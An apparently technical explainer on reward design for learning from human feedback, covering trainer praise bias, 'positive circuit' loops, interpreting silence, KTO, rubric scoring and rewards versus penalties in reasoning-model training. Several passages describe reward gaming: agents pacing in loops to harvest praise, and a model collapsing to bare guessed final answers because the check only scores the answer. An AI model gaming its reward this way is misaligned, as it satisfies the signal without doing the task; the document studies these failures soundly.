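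The agent treated every reward as feedback on its last action, but many trainers were trying to tell it what to do next. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) report that 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. An empty bowl on a shelf is no achievement, so the reward was presumably a hint to pick it up. Suppose the robot has just turned towards the shelf when it receives this hint as a reward of +1. With the study's step size of 0.3 and all estimates at zero, the value of turning rises to 0.3, and the value of picking up the bowl stays at zero.

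Trainers also praised more than they criticised. On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive, and most trainers already favoured praise in the first quarter of the session, when the robot was doing little right. Thomaz and her colleagues offer two explanations. People may treat the robot as a pupil who needs encouragement, and several said they thought it would learn better from praise. Or they may give up on criticism because it seems to have no effect, since a Q-learning agent doesn't act on a criticism until it returns to the same situation, which can take a long time.

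Later experiments support the second explanation. CogSci Summaries, a website that summarises research papers, describes a version of the game in which the robot could undo an action after criticism, for example by putting down what it had picked up. Trainers felt less ignored and the robot learned faster. In another version, people directed their rewards at the robot itself instead of at the kitchen in general, and the amounts of praise and criticism evened out. So the interface causes at least part of the positive bias.

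Thomaz and Breazeal proposed giving trainers three separate channels for feedback, guidance and motivation. Before the robot acted, guidance would limit its choice to actions involving the object the trainer pointed at. Feedback would update its value estimates afterwards. Their first algorithm treated motivation as ordinary reward, but a separate button for it can still help. In a later study, trainers who had an encouragement button put less encouragement into their feedback.

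None of these channels separates positive from negative reward. But in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue that the sign matters too, because criticism is about what the trainer wants next as well as what just happened. A learner that only subtracts a number for criticism misses the trainer's request to go back. In her thesis, also called *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) concludes that a learner can learn more efficiently and robustly if it interprets praise and criticism differently.

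### Praise that teaches an agent to go in circles

A maze robot that receives a reward of +1 per step wanders until time runs out. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found that human trainers create the same problem by accident. They first looked at 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five had given more positive than negative reward, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game, but their trainers had mostly praised them.

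Suppose a trainer presses +1 whenever a robot steps towards the goal and does nothing when it steps back. A robot that paces between two cells earns an average of 0.5 per move. With a discount factor of 0.99, pacing forever yields a total discounted reward of about 50, while reaching the goal ends the reward. Knox and Stone call such a loop a "positive circuit".

To see how often people create a positive circuit, they recruited trainers online for a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Software fitted a model to each trainer's key presses, and the agent planned its moves to maximise the reward that this model predicted. Of the 42 fitted models, 35 contained a positive circuit, including half of those from trainers who gave mostly negative reward. Agents reached the goal less often as the discount factor rose from 0 to 1. At high discount factors, which make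 agents look far ahead, those that reached the goal had received a larger share of negative reward than those that never did.

Setting the discount factor to 0 avoids the problem, because the agent then does whatever the trainer would praise most at that moment. But the trainer then has to teach every move. Knox and Stone's other remedy was to make the task continuing, so that agents went straight back to the start after reaching the goal and could go on earning praise. Agents then did well at every discount factor below 1. Those with high discount factors also learned something about the goal itself. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successful agents with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way, while none of those with a factor below 0.9 did.

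The remedy worked less well when the agent mostly updated its estimates for cells near its current position, as learners in large worlds usually must. The median number of steps before it first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250. Knox and Stone suspect that praise made familiar cells look better than unvisited ones, whose estimates were still zero. Sun and colleagues found the same effect when they added a positive constant to every reward.

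### What silence means

Trainers often give no feedback. Some algorithms ignore the silence and others record a reward of zero. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that the meaning of silence depends on the trainer. If a dog trainer gives treats and never scolds, a missing treat means the dog got it wrong, whereas silence from a trainer who only scolds means approval.

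They model this with three probabilities. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action she thinks is right with probability $\mu^+$, and stays silent after one she thinks is wrong with probability $\mu^-$. The chance of silence is then

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

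Suppose an agent can move in four directions, only one is right, and it has no idea which. It picks one and hears nothing. With ε at 5% and each μ at either 10% or 90%, the same silence leads to three different conclusions:

| Trainer's habit | Silence if right | Silence if wrong | Chance the move was right, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises, rarely criticises | 14% | 86% | 5% |
| Does both | 10% | 10% | 25% |
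| Criticises, rarely praises | 86% | 14% | 67% |

Loftin and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which people taught a cartoon dog to chase rats. In 125 of 227 training sessions with volunteers, the trainer mostly praised right actions and stayed silent about mistakes. The trainer responded to both right and wrong actions in 93 sessions, mainly punished in 6, and rarely responded in 3. The researchers recruited partly from dog-training forums, where people favour treats over punishment. Paid online workers who trained the same dog responded to both right and wrong actions in 151 of 178 sessions and relied on praise in only 25. A designer therefore can't assume that silence means the same thing from different groups of trainers.

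Their Bayesian learner treats each response as evidence about which action is right, instead of as an amount to average. It reached a perfect policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two learners that averaged numbers. It used only the last response to each action, so trainers could correct their mistakes, while the other two added all the responses together. This comparison doesn't show that silence is useful, because the Bayesian learner assumed a balanced trainer, which makes silence uninformative. A smaller second study gives better evidence on silence. In that study, a version that worked out the trainer's habits during training learned the full behaviour in fewer steps than the version that assumed balance.

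### Comparisons have no zero

Comparisons avoid some of these difficulties. If a trainer has to choose between two answers to the same prompt, she can't stay silent, and it doesn't matter whether she is generous or strict. Reward models for language models therefore often learn from pairs. The standard formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each answer a score $r$ and predicts that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

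$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as likely as possible. If two answers have scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that people prefer the first. It gives the same 73% for scores of −5 and −6, so the comparisons don't reveal whether both answers are good, both are terrible, or only one is good. People also compare only answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would fit the data equally well. An answer that scores 2 on one question is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores −5 on another.

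The size of the gap measures how consistently people prefer one answer, not how much better that answer is. If 99% of people prefer the version without a spelling mistake, the gap is 4.6. The gap is only 0.7 if two-thirds prefer an answer containing a warning that could save a life and the rest don't notice the warning.

The missing zero doesn't affect group-relative training, which subtracts the average score for the prompt. It matters when the designer compares a score with a fixed number. Suppose she gives a reward of 0 for declining to answer. If two possible answers score 2 and 1, the language model learns to answer. If they score −5 and −6, it learns to decline, even though the human judgements were identical. The same problem arises if she keeps only answers with positive scores as examples for later training.

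There are several ways to supply a zero. The designer can write a reference answer for each prompt and subtract its score, which cancels the prompt's arbitrary constant. Or she can centre the scores, for instance by adding a small penalty on $(r_a + r_b)^2$ during training, which pulls the average of each pair towards zero. Suppose the reference answer scores 4 on the first prompt and −7 on the second:

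| | Raw scores | Minus the reference | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 2 and 1 | −2 and −3 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| Second prompt | −5 and −6 | 2 and 1 | 0.5 and −0.5 |

Comparing the answers with the reference reverses the impression the raw scores gave. On the first prompt, both answers are worse than the reference, and people would prefer the better one to the reference only 12% of the time. On the second prompt, both answers are better than the reference. But if the reference is poor, a score of zero means a poor answer. Centring makes the scores tidier but adds no information, and it always labels one answer in a pair positive and the other negative, even if both are dangerous.

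Only absolute judgements can set the zero point of the reward scale, as the safe and unsafe labels do for Safe RLHF's cost model. But absolute labels again depend on how strict each rater is, since two people may agree on which answer is better and disagree on whether either is acceptable. A sensible compromise is to use comparisons to rank the answers and a smaller number of absolute labels to set the zero.

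### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

A chat service with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collects ratings of individual responses and hardly any comparisons between pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (*KTO*, 2024) for this kind of data. It is named after two psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

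The method trains the language model directly, without a reward model. It defines the reward of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by how much more likely the answer has become since training started:

$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. In the form that *SLIME* (2026) gives, the loss for one answer is

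$$\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big) & \text{if people liked it}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)) & \text{if people disliked it}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far, on average, the model has moved from its starting point. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable answers count, and β controls how quickly the curve flattens.

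Suppose β is 0.5, $z_0$ is 1, and an answer is now about 20 times as likely as at the start, so $r$ is 3. The sigmoid of 0.5 × (3 − 1) is 0.73. With both weights at 1, a thumbs-up gives a loss of 0.27 and a thumbs-down gives 0.73. Learning is driven by the slope of the loss, which has a size of 0.098 in both cases, and makes the answer more likely after a thumbs-up and less likely after a thumbs-down. Setting $\lambda_U$ to 2 doubles the push from a thumbs-down.

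If the answer has become about 8,000 times *less* likely, $r$ is −9 and the slope falls to 0.0033, a thirtieth of what it was. This is useful for a disliked answer, because training largely stops lowering the probability of an answer that is already very unlikely. But a thumbs-up on the same answer has an equally small effect, so KTO does little to restore good answers that training has made very unlikely.

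In KTO, the human label sets the direction of the update. The reference point $z_0$ resembles a baseline but changes only the update's size, so a thumbs-up never pushes an answer's probability down. The baseline in group-relative training can also change the direction, because a good answer in a group of better ones has a negative advantage and becomes less likely.

The liked or disliked label also decides which weight applies. In prospect theory, by contrast, losses weigh more because they fall below the reference point. A liked answer with $r$ below the reference point $z_0$ would therefore count as a loss, yet it still gets $\lambda_D$, the weight for liked answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues justify this by assuming that all liked answers will have positive rewards and all disliked ones negative rewards by the end of training.

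The separate weights have a more practical use when one label is rare. With 1,000 thumbs-up and 10,000 thumbs-down, setting $\lambda_D$ to 10 and $\lambda_U$ to 1 gives both groups the same total weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this by discarding 90% of the desirable answers in their data, which left one for every ten undesirable ones. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO on the remaining data matched or exceeded one trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the full set of pairs. Like KTO, DPO does not use a reward model, but it needs pairs. With the full data, KTO was competitive with DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters.

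These results show that the pairing itself is less valuable than it seems. They are weaker evidence about real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the test started with pairs and treated the losing answer in each as undesirable. If someone preferred one good answer to another, the test labeled the other undesirable even though she would have given it a thumbs-up.

Researchers have since applied KTO to other kinds of model. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it for models that produce text by refining a whole passage over several steps, on the grounds that it suits scarce or lopsided feedback. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) uses it for a much smaller learner, a classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and outputs the probability that an answer is good. The paper shows that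 in this setting KTO reduces to a variant of logistic regression that has separate weights for the two labels and gives less weight to examples the classifier is already sure of. An ordinary classifier with unequal weights can therefore provide much of what KTO gains from treating thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels separately.

### Only praise, or only criticism

Sometimes only one kind of label exists, as when a company has a log of complaints but no record of satisfied customers. In *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) extended a family of methods that raise the likelihood of good answers but make no use of bad ones. Their version has a separate term for each, so the designer can adjust the weight of either or leave one out. They report that it learns stably even from negative feedback alone, which earlier methods handled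 poorly.

Training a model only to make approved answers more likely is fairly safe, because once it produces them in the right proportions, it can't fit them any better. Training it to make rejected answers less likely has no such limit if the objective rewards low log-probability. Halving the probability of a bad answer lowers its log-probability by 0.69 whether the probability was 10% or one in a billion, so the objective can keep improving forever.

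A pull towards the starting model can stop this if it is strong enough. Suppose a quarter of the starting model's answers are bad, and training on samples of them maximises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

where β sets the strength of the pull. Setting the derivative to zero gives the share of bad answers at the best point:

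$$\frac{0.25\beta - 1}{\beta - 1}$$

| Strength of the pull, β | Bad answers after training |
|---|---|
| 20 | 21% |
| 8 | 14% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 4 | 0% |
| Below 4 | no stable optimum |

If the pull is below 4, the first term wins and the objective grows without limit as the bad answers vanish. If it is far above 4, the model hardly improves. The threshold is one divided by the share of bad answers, so a fault that appears in 1% of answers needs a pull of more than 100. Rare failures are therefore the hardest to train away by this route. (How the penalty can damage good answers along the way is a separate problem.)

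The pull also determines what replaces the bad answers. In this calculation, the probability of each remaining answer grows in proportion to its starting probability. That works well if the starting model already gives good answers most of the time. It also means that criticism alone can remove faults but can't identify a better answer that the model rarely gives. Approved answers, when available, supply that information.

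### Rubrics that add merits and subtract faults

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a whole answer without giving reasons. A *rubric* lists specific criteria, with points for each, and a person or another language model checks which ones apply. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests medical conversations using criteria written by doctors. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the total is divided by the maximum possible score.

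Suppose someone describes chest pain. The rubric gives a response 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about medicines and 2 for a clear explanation, and subtracts 8 for inventing a drug dose.

| Answer | Merits | Faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: does everything right, then invents a dose | 10 | −8 | 2 |
| B: clear but says little | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C: advises emergency care and nothing else | 5 | 0 | 5 |

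A and B have the same total, just as the warehouse robot's damaging trip had the same reward as a small, harmless delivery. If the three answers form one group, their mean is 3, so A and B both have an advantage of −1 before any division by the standard deviation, and training discourages them equally. The language model can't learn from this that it should have removed one sentence from A but added several to B. The penalty on A also discourages its correct advice to call an ambulance. If the group contained only A and an empty answer with a total of 0, A would have a positive advantage, and training would make the invented dose more likely.

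Replacing "−8 for inventing a dose" with "+8 for not inventing one" removes every negative number from the rubric, but it doesn't help. It adds 8 points to every answer to that prompt, so their order and their advantages stay the same. The percentage scores do change. An empty answer goes from 0% to 8 points out of 18, or 44%, which matters to anyone who averages the percentages or sets a pass mark.

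Setting a minimum score of zero is worse because it erases differences between bad answers. Without the minimum, an answer whose only scoring feature is an invented dose scores −8, and an empty answer scores 0. With the minimum, both score 0, so training no longer favors giving an empty answer over inventing a dose.

If good advice should never make up for an invented dose, the designer can check for invented doses separately and fail any answer that contains one, or limit how often they occur. She can also keep the sum for training and record the score on each criterion beside it. That record is most useful when the checker makes mistakes. If the checker misses half of the invented doses, the average deduction shrinks from 8 to 4, so answers like A average 6 points and overtake C. The rising total would look like progress, and the designer could find out why it rose only by checking the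 faults separately.

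## What rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones each do

The automatic checks used for mathematics and programming are much cruder than a rubric, because they only mark an answer right or wrong. The designer can reward right answers, penalise wrong ones, or do both. On average, these choices produce the same update. Researchers have still found large differences between them, which must come from the ways real training departs from that average.

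### The same update twice

Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly, summed over all the right answers. If right answers earn +1 and wrong ones earn nothing, training maximises $p$. If wrong answers earn −1 and right ones earn nothing, training minimises $1-p$, which is the same as maximising $p$.

The gradients match too, by the same cancellation as in the proof that a baseline adds no bias:

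$$\text{Rewards alone:}\quad \sum_{y\ \text{right}} \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \sum_{y\ \text{right}}\nabla\pi(y) = \nabla p$$

$$\text{Penalties alone:}\quad -\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = -\nabla(1-p) = \nabla p$$

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, write the general update with a weight $w_S$ on successes and a weight $w_F$ on failures. With the two results above, it reduces to a single gradient:

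$$w_S\,p\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi\mid\text{right}] - w_F\,(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi\mid\text{wrong}] = (w_S+w_F)\,\nabla p$$

The split between the two weights drops out. Only their sum is left, and it acts like a step size.

Any such pair of weights is also equivalent to a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a baseline equal to the failure weight divided by the sum of the two weights.

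| Training signal | $w_S$ | $w_F$ | Sum | Equivalent baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalties alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both, at ±1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both, with rewards cut to 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Group mean subtracted | $1-p$ | $p$ | 1 | $p$ |

A designer who chooses between rewards and penalties is therefore choosing a baseline. Chung and colleagues found that a low baseline makes an agent commit early to whatever it happens to try, while a high one keeps it exploring. If language models behave like the agents in their bandit experiments, training with rewards alone should narrow a model's answers faster than training with penalties alone.

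The last row of the table implies that right answers supply three-quarters of the average update on a problem the model solves a quarter of the time, but only a quarter on one it solves three-quarters of the time. Under group-relative training, the model therefore learns hard problems mostly from its right answers and easy ones mostly from its wrong answers, at least on average.

The shared objective does not encourage a model to keep its answers varied. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which does the same calculation for a classifier, notes that rewarding the correct answer with 1 and any other with 0 makes accuracy the objective, and that the resulting model is likely to be overconfident. Penalties alone have the same objective, so if they preserve variety, it is an effect of the path training takes.

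The proof assumes that the samples come from the current model, that there are enough of them to average out, and that every right answer has one weight and every wrong answer another. Training code breaks all three assumptions. It typically samples a handful of answers per prompt, reuses them for several updates, clips updates that have moved too far, and passes the result to an optimiser that rescales it. Training on only the right answers or only the wrong ones also discards part of the data.

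### What a single sample does

Suppose a model is generating its next token, the fragment of text it produces in one step. One wrong token has a probability of 0.6, the right token has 0.3, and another wrong token has 0.1. Training samples one token and takes a step of size 1 along the gradient of that token's log-probability to reward it, or against the gradient to penalise it.

| Update | Chance of this sample | Wrong | Right | Other |
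|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Reward the right token | 30% | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Penalise the wrong token | 60% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Penalise the other token | 10% | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Rewarding the right token nearly doubles its probability and makes both wrong tokens less likely. Penalising the common wrong token raises the right token's probability by less, and also makes the rare wrong token more likely. Penalising the rare wrong token mostly raises the probability of the common one, and the right token becomes less likely.

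Rewarding the right answer and penalising the wrong ones still change the scores by the same amount on average. The reward changes the three scores, before they are converted to probabilities, by −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1. It is given on 30% of samples, so the average changes are −0.18, +0.21 and −0.03. The changes from the two penalties, weighted by how often each penalty is given, add up to the same three numbers.

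But the model takes its steps one sample at a time. Averaged over the possible samples, the right token has a probability of about 0.39 after a step under rewards alone and 0.38 under penalties alone, so accuracy is almost the same. Entropy falls from 0.898 to 0.896 under rewards and rises to 0.925 under penalties. A single step along the average update would have raised it to 0.939 in either case. These figures use a step of size 1, which is far larger than anyone would use on a real language model. The entropy gap shrinks with the step size, but a model takes many steps, so small differences can add up.

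Rewards also keep changing a model that has stopped making mistakes. Suppose a prompt has two right answers, each with a probability of 50%, and the model never gives a wrong one. With rewards alone, the average update is zero, but at a step size of 1, the first answer the model samples rises to 73%, which makes it more likely to be sampled again. After enough samples, one answer usually dominates, although neither is better. Penalties alone do not change this model because there are no wrong answers to penalise.

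### Training on mistakes alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained one version of a model only by rewarding right answers and another only by penalising wrong ones. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics, and Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model. The training data were the 7,500 problems of MATH, a collection of competition questions. In each round the model answered 1,024 problems eight times each. For comparison, they also ran GRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older method whose baseline is a learned value estimate.

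They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. For the larger model they sampled $n = 256$ answers to each test problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed the chance that $k$ answers picked from these would include a correct one:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A problem that the model solves 8 times in 256 counts for 3% at $k=1$, about 90% at $k=64$ and 100% at $k=256$. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliable the model is, and Pass@256 how many problems it can solve at all with a lot of luck. These are the results for the larger model on the MATH test set, in per cent:

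| Training | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 83.7 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| Rewards alone | 74.1 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 89.3 | 91.2 |
| Penalties alone | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 93.6 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 96.3 |
| Penalties plus rewards of 0.1 | 76.6 | 87.1 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.7 |

Training with rewards alone made the model more reliable but narrower. It did worse than before training when given four or more tries, and its score at 256 tries fell by 5.7 points. Training with penalties alone improved Pass@1 by 12.5 points, slightly more than rewards alone, without lowering the score at 256 tries. The identity predicts that a model can improve this much without being rewarded for right answers, but the size of the gap between the two models at high $k$ is surprising.

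The two smaller tests show the same pattern at high $k$, but differ on which method is best at $k=1$. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard competition problems, training on rewards alone gave the best Pass@1 of any method, at 11.6%, compared with 10.0% for penalties alone. With 256 tries, the model trained on rewards alone solved 13 problems (43.3%) and the one trained on penalties alone solved 16 (53.3%), compared with 14 (46.7%) for the model before this training. On AMC23, another competition set, the model trained on rewards alone solved 92.5% of problems with 256 tries, while the model trained on penalties alone and the model before this training both solved 100%.

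The last row of the table shows the variant that Zhu and colleagues recommend, which keeps the full penalty and multiplies the reward by 0.1. It tied for the best Pass@1 on MATH and had the best score on AIME at every $k$ above 1. At 256 tries, it beat penalties alone by only one problem on AIME and fell behind on AMC23, at 97.5%. Stability is a stronger argument for the variant, because training on penalties alone made the model noticeably worse after hundreds of updates, while training with the variant did not.

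The results don't include a run that used both rewards and penalties at full strength without other changes, so they can't show that 0.1 is better than 1. The PPO and GRPO runs also included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, which the runs with only rewards or only penalties did not. Those rewards-only and penalties-only runs can be compared more directly with each other, because they differed only in which answers they used.

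Qwen3-4B can answer with or without reasoning at length first. Zhu and colleagues trained it with long reasoning switched off. Its Pass@1 on MATH reached 94.0% with penalties alone and 93.9% with GRPO, almost matching the 94.5% that the original model scores with long reasoning switched on. Training with rewards alone didn't improve the model and clearly lowered its scores on MATH and AMC23.

#### Why penalties might preserve variety

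During training, entropy fell quickly under rewards alone and stayed close to its starting level under penalties alone, with PPO and GRPO in between. Zhu and colleagues explain this through the gradients for individual tokens. A penalty barely changes the score of a token the model is nearly certain of, because the change is proportional to one minus the token's probability. This protects ordinary grammar that appears in a wrong answer, but rewards have the same property, so it can't explain the difference in entropy. A penalty also raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the model's second choice gains most. The penalty also stops once the model no longer makes the mistake.

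They contrast this with an entropy bonus, a common way to keep a model exploring by rewarding it for spreading its probability. In the three-token example, the bonus would work against the model's existing probabilities, raising the score of the 10% token by more than that of the right one (0.14 against 0.09, for a unit step) because the 10% token is less likely. Penalising the common wrong token instead follows those probabilities, raising the right token by 0.3 and the 10% token by 0.1.

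Zhu and colleagues' analysis understates the effect of penalties because it differentiates a token's probability instead of its log-probability. This multiplies each change by the probability of the sampled token, so the penalty on the 10% token would have a tenth of its effect. But the loss they trained with, given in their appendix, divides the token's probability by its value at the time of sampling. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows that for a fresh sample the gradient of this ratio is the gradient of the log-probability, so the extra factor disappears. An unlucky penalty on a rare token therefore has its full effect in training.

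### Where one-sided training breaks down

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with three starting models and got much less encouraging results. They used DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, as the method that learns from both right and wrong answers.

| Starting model | Rewards alone | Penalties alone | Both |
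|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math, specialised for mathematics | Improves | Improves | Improves most |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model | Drops sharply, then recovers by guessing | Fluctuates, with garbled text | Improves |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, already trained to reason at length | Gets worse | Gets worse | Improves |

When trained only with rewards for right answers, Qwen3-8B-Base gave shorter and shorter answers until it wrote just the final answer, with no working. The check covers only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof. On average, rewards alone should still favour whichever style is right more often. But a model can settle on guessing before that average effect shows, because each lucky guess makes guessing more likely and an unlucky one has no direct effect.

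With penalties alone, the same model's reward went up and down without lasting progress, and some of its answers turned into strings of nonsense characters. Tang and colleagues explain that each penalty moves probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones, and most unlikely tokens don't belong in the sentence. Training penalises nonsense too, but each penalty acts directly only on an answer the model has sampled, and there are far more ways to write nonsense than to make a sensible mistake.

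These results contradict Zhu and colleagues less than they seem to. On the mathematics model, which both groups used, Tang and colleagues found that penalties alone kept Pass@32 about level with DAPO. They also trained for 300 steps on a different set of problems, and Zhu and colleagues had seen training with penalties alone go wrong after hundreds of updates. Tang and colleagues made 16 updates from each batch of samples, compared with four for Zhu and colleagues, and left out the small entropy bonus that Zhu and colleagues added to every run. Any of these differences might have contributed to the collapse.

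Tang and colleagues also counted short word sequences in the models' answers. When models were trained with rewards alone, more sequences had already appeared in earlier correct answers, while training with penalties alone produced more new ones. They interpret this to mean that rewards sharpen what a model already does and penalties help it discover new reasoning. However, the measure doesn't distinguish new reasoning from gibberish, and at least one model trained on penalties produced both long answers and gibberish.

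#### The ratio of 0.5

On the mathematics model, Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages of right or wrong answers by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. The ratio between the two multipliers mattered more than their size. For example, doubling the advantages of right answers had much the same effect as halving those of wrong answers. Results on problems outside the training set were best when the multiplier for right answers was half the multiplier for wrong ones. They didn't test the ratio on the other two models.

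This 0.5 isn't comparable with the 0.1 that Zhu and colleagues chose, because they multiplied raw rewards of +1, while Tang and colleagues multiplied advantages that already depended on the group. In the earlier group with two right answers out of eight, the advantages were +1.73 and −0.58. Halving the positive one leaves 0.87, so each right answer still has 1.5 times the weight of a wrong one. Under Zhu and colleagues' scheme, a right answer has a tenth of the weight of a wrong one.

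Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, ran similar tests on open-ended medical questions, where answers have scores instead of a right-or-wrong mark. They counted an answer as positive if it scored at least its group's average. With Qwen3-8B as the starting model, rewards alone again lowered entropy and shortened answers, and penalties alone did the opposite. The best ratio was about 1 to 5, based on two automatic measures of how closely an answer matched a reference text. On one of the two test sets, both of these measures favoured penalties, but a language model acting as judge gave 0.783 to the model trained on rewards alone and 0.544 to the one trained on penalties alone.

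#### Choosing tokens as well as signs

The three-token example showed that a penalty doesn't always spread probability out. Penalising the common wrong token raised entropy from 0.90 to 0.98, but penalising the rare one cut it to 0.69. *BAPO* (2025) gives the general rule that rewarding likely tokens or penalising unlikely ones concentrates a model's probability, while rewarding unlikely tokens or penalising likely ones spreads it.

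Tang and colleagues confirmed this pattern by strengthening or weakening one group of tokens at a time, then used it to build a method called A3PO. Early in training, A3PO doubles the advantages of the least likely 20% of tokens in right answers and the most likely 20% in wrong answers, the two groups that keep entropy up. The extra weight shrinks gradually to zero over the first 200 of the 300 steps, because keeping it on wrong answers made training unstable.

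These are the average scores over five tests of mathematics, science and programming:

| Starting model | DAPO | Rewards cut to 0.1 | A3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 36.3 | 37.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.1 | 45.3 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.1 | 60.9 | 63.4 |

The middle column shows the variant from Zhu and colleagues, which beat DAPO by about a point on all three models, including the two on which penalties alone had failed. So the evidence is stronger for emphasising penalties than for using them alone.

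Both halves of A3PO seem to help. On three mathematics tests with Qwen3-8B-Base, the average was 48.3 with neither half, 50.8 with either one and 53.2 with both. Keeping the extra weight constant gave 51.8. These scores are all somewhat inflated, because Tang and colleagues tested each model every five steps and reported the version with the best average on the same five benchmarks. A run that collapsed late could still score well. They did this for every method, which makes the comparison fairer, but picking the best version favours methods whose scores fluctuate.

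### Which departures from the average matter

If rewards and penalties are equivalent under exact averages, any difference between them has to come from something in real training. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (June 2026) computed the gradient from right answers alone, from wrong answers alone and from both, and compared their directions. Each layer's gradient is a large matrix, so the study took the 128 input directions in which each gradient is strongest and reported the average angle between two such sets. An angle of 0° means that the sets span the same directions. Two random sets in a layer with a few thousand inputs would be about 80° apart.

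The gradient from right answers was larger than the one from wrong answers (122% of the full gradient's size, against 92%), but its direction was further from the full gradient's (40.5° away, against 28.0°). The paper concludes that correcting errors drives training more than reinforcing successes does.

The angles don't fully support that conclusion. For a single prompt with exact averages, both angles would be zero, so part of what the study measured is sampling noise. If a batch contains more wrong answers than right ones, the wrong ones give a less noisy estimate, which would make their angle smaller and the gradient from right answers larger, as observed. The mix of easy and hard problems also affects the angles, since right answers contribute more to the update on hard problems. The measure also ignores sign, so a gradient and its opposite are 0° apart. Measuring the angle for a random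 half of the batch would have helped show how much of the difference is due to the sign of the advantage.

The study also compared the gradient after several updates on the same batch with the gradient that fresh samples would have given. With clipping, the two were almost equal in size but about 47° apart. Without clipping, the gradient grew to about 200 times its normal size and still pointed in a different direction. So reusing samples changes the gradient's direction, and clipping controls its size without correcting that change.

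Clipping can also limit penalties on high-probability tokens without limiting rewards for them. With the clip range of 0.2 that Zhu and colleagues used, further updates on a batch stop raising a rewarded token's probability once it has grown by 20%, and stop lowering a penalised token's probability once it has shrunk by 20%. If a token starts at 90%, clipping stops the penalty at 72% but never stops the reward, because the limit would be 108%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* warns more generally that a result about average gradients doesn't directly apply to clipped updates or to what an optimiser does with them.

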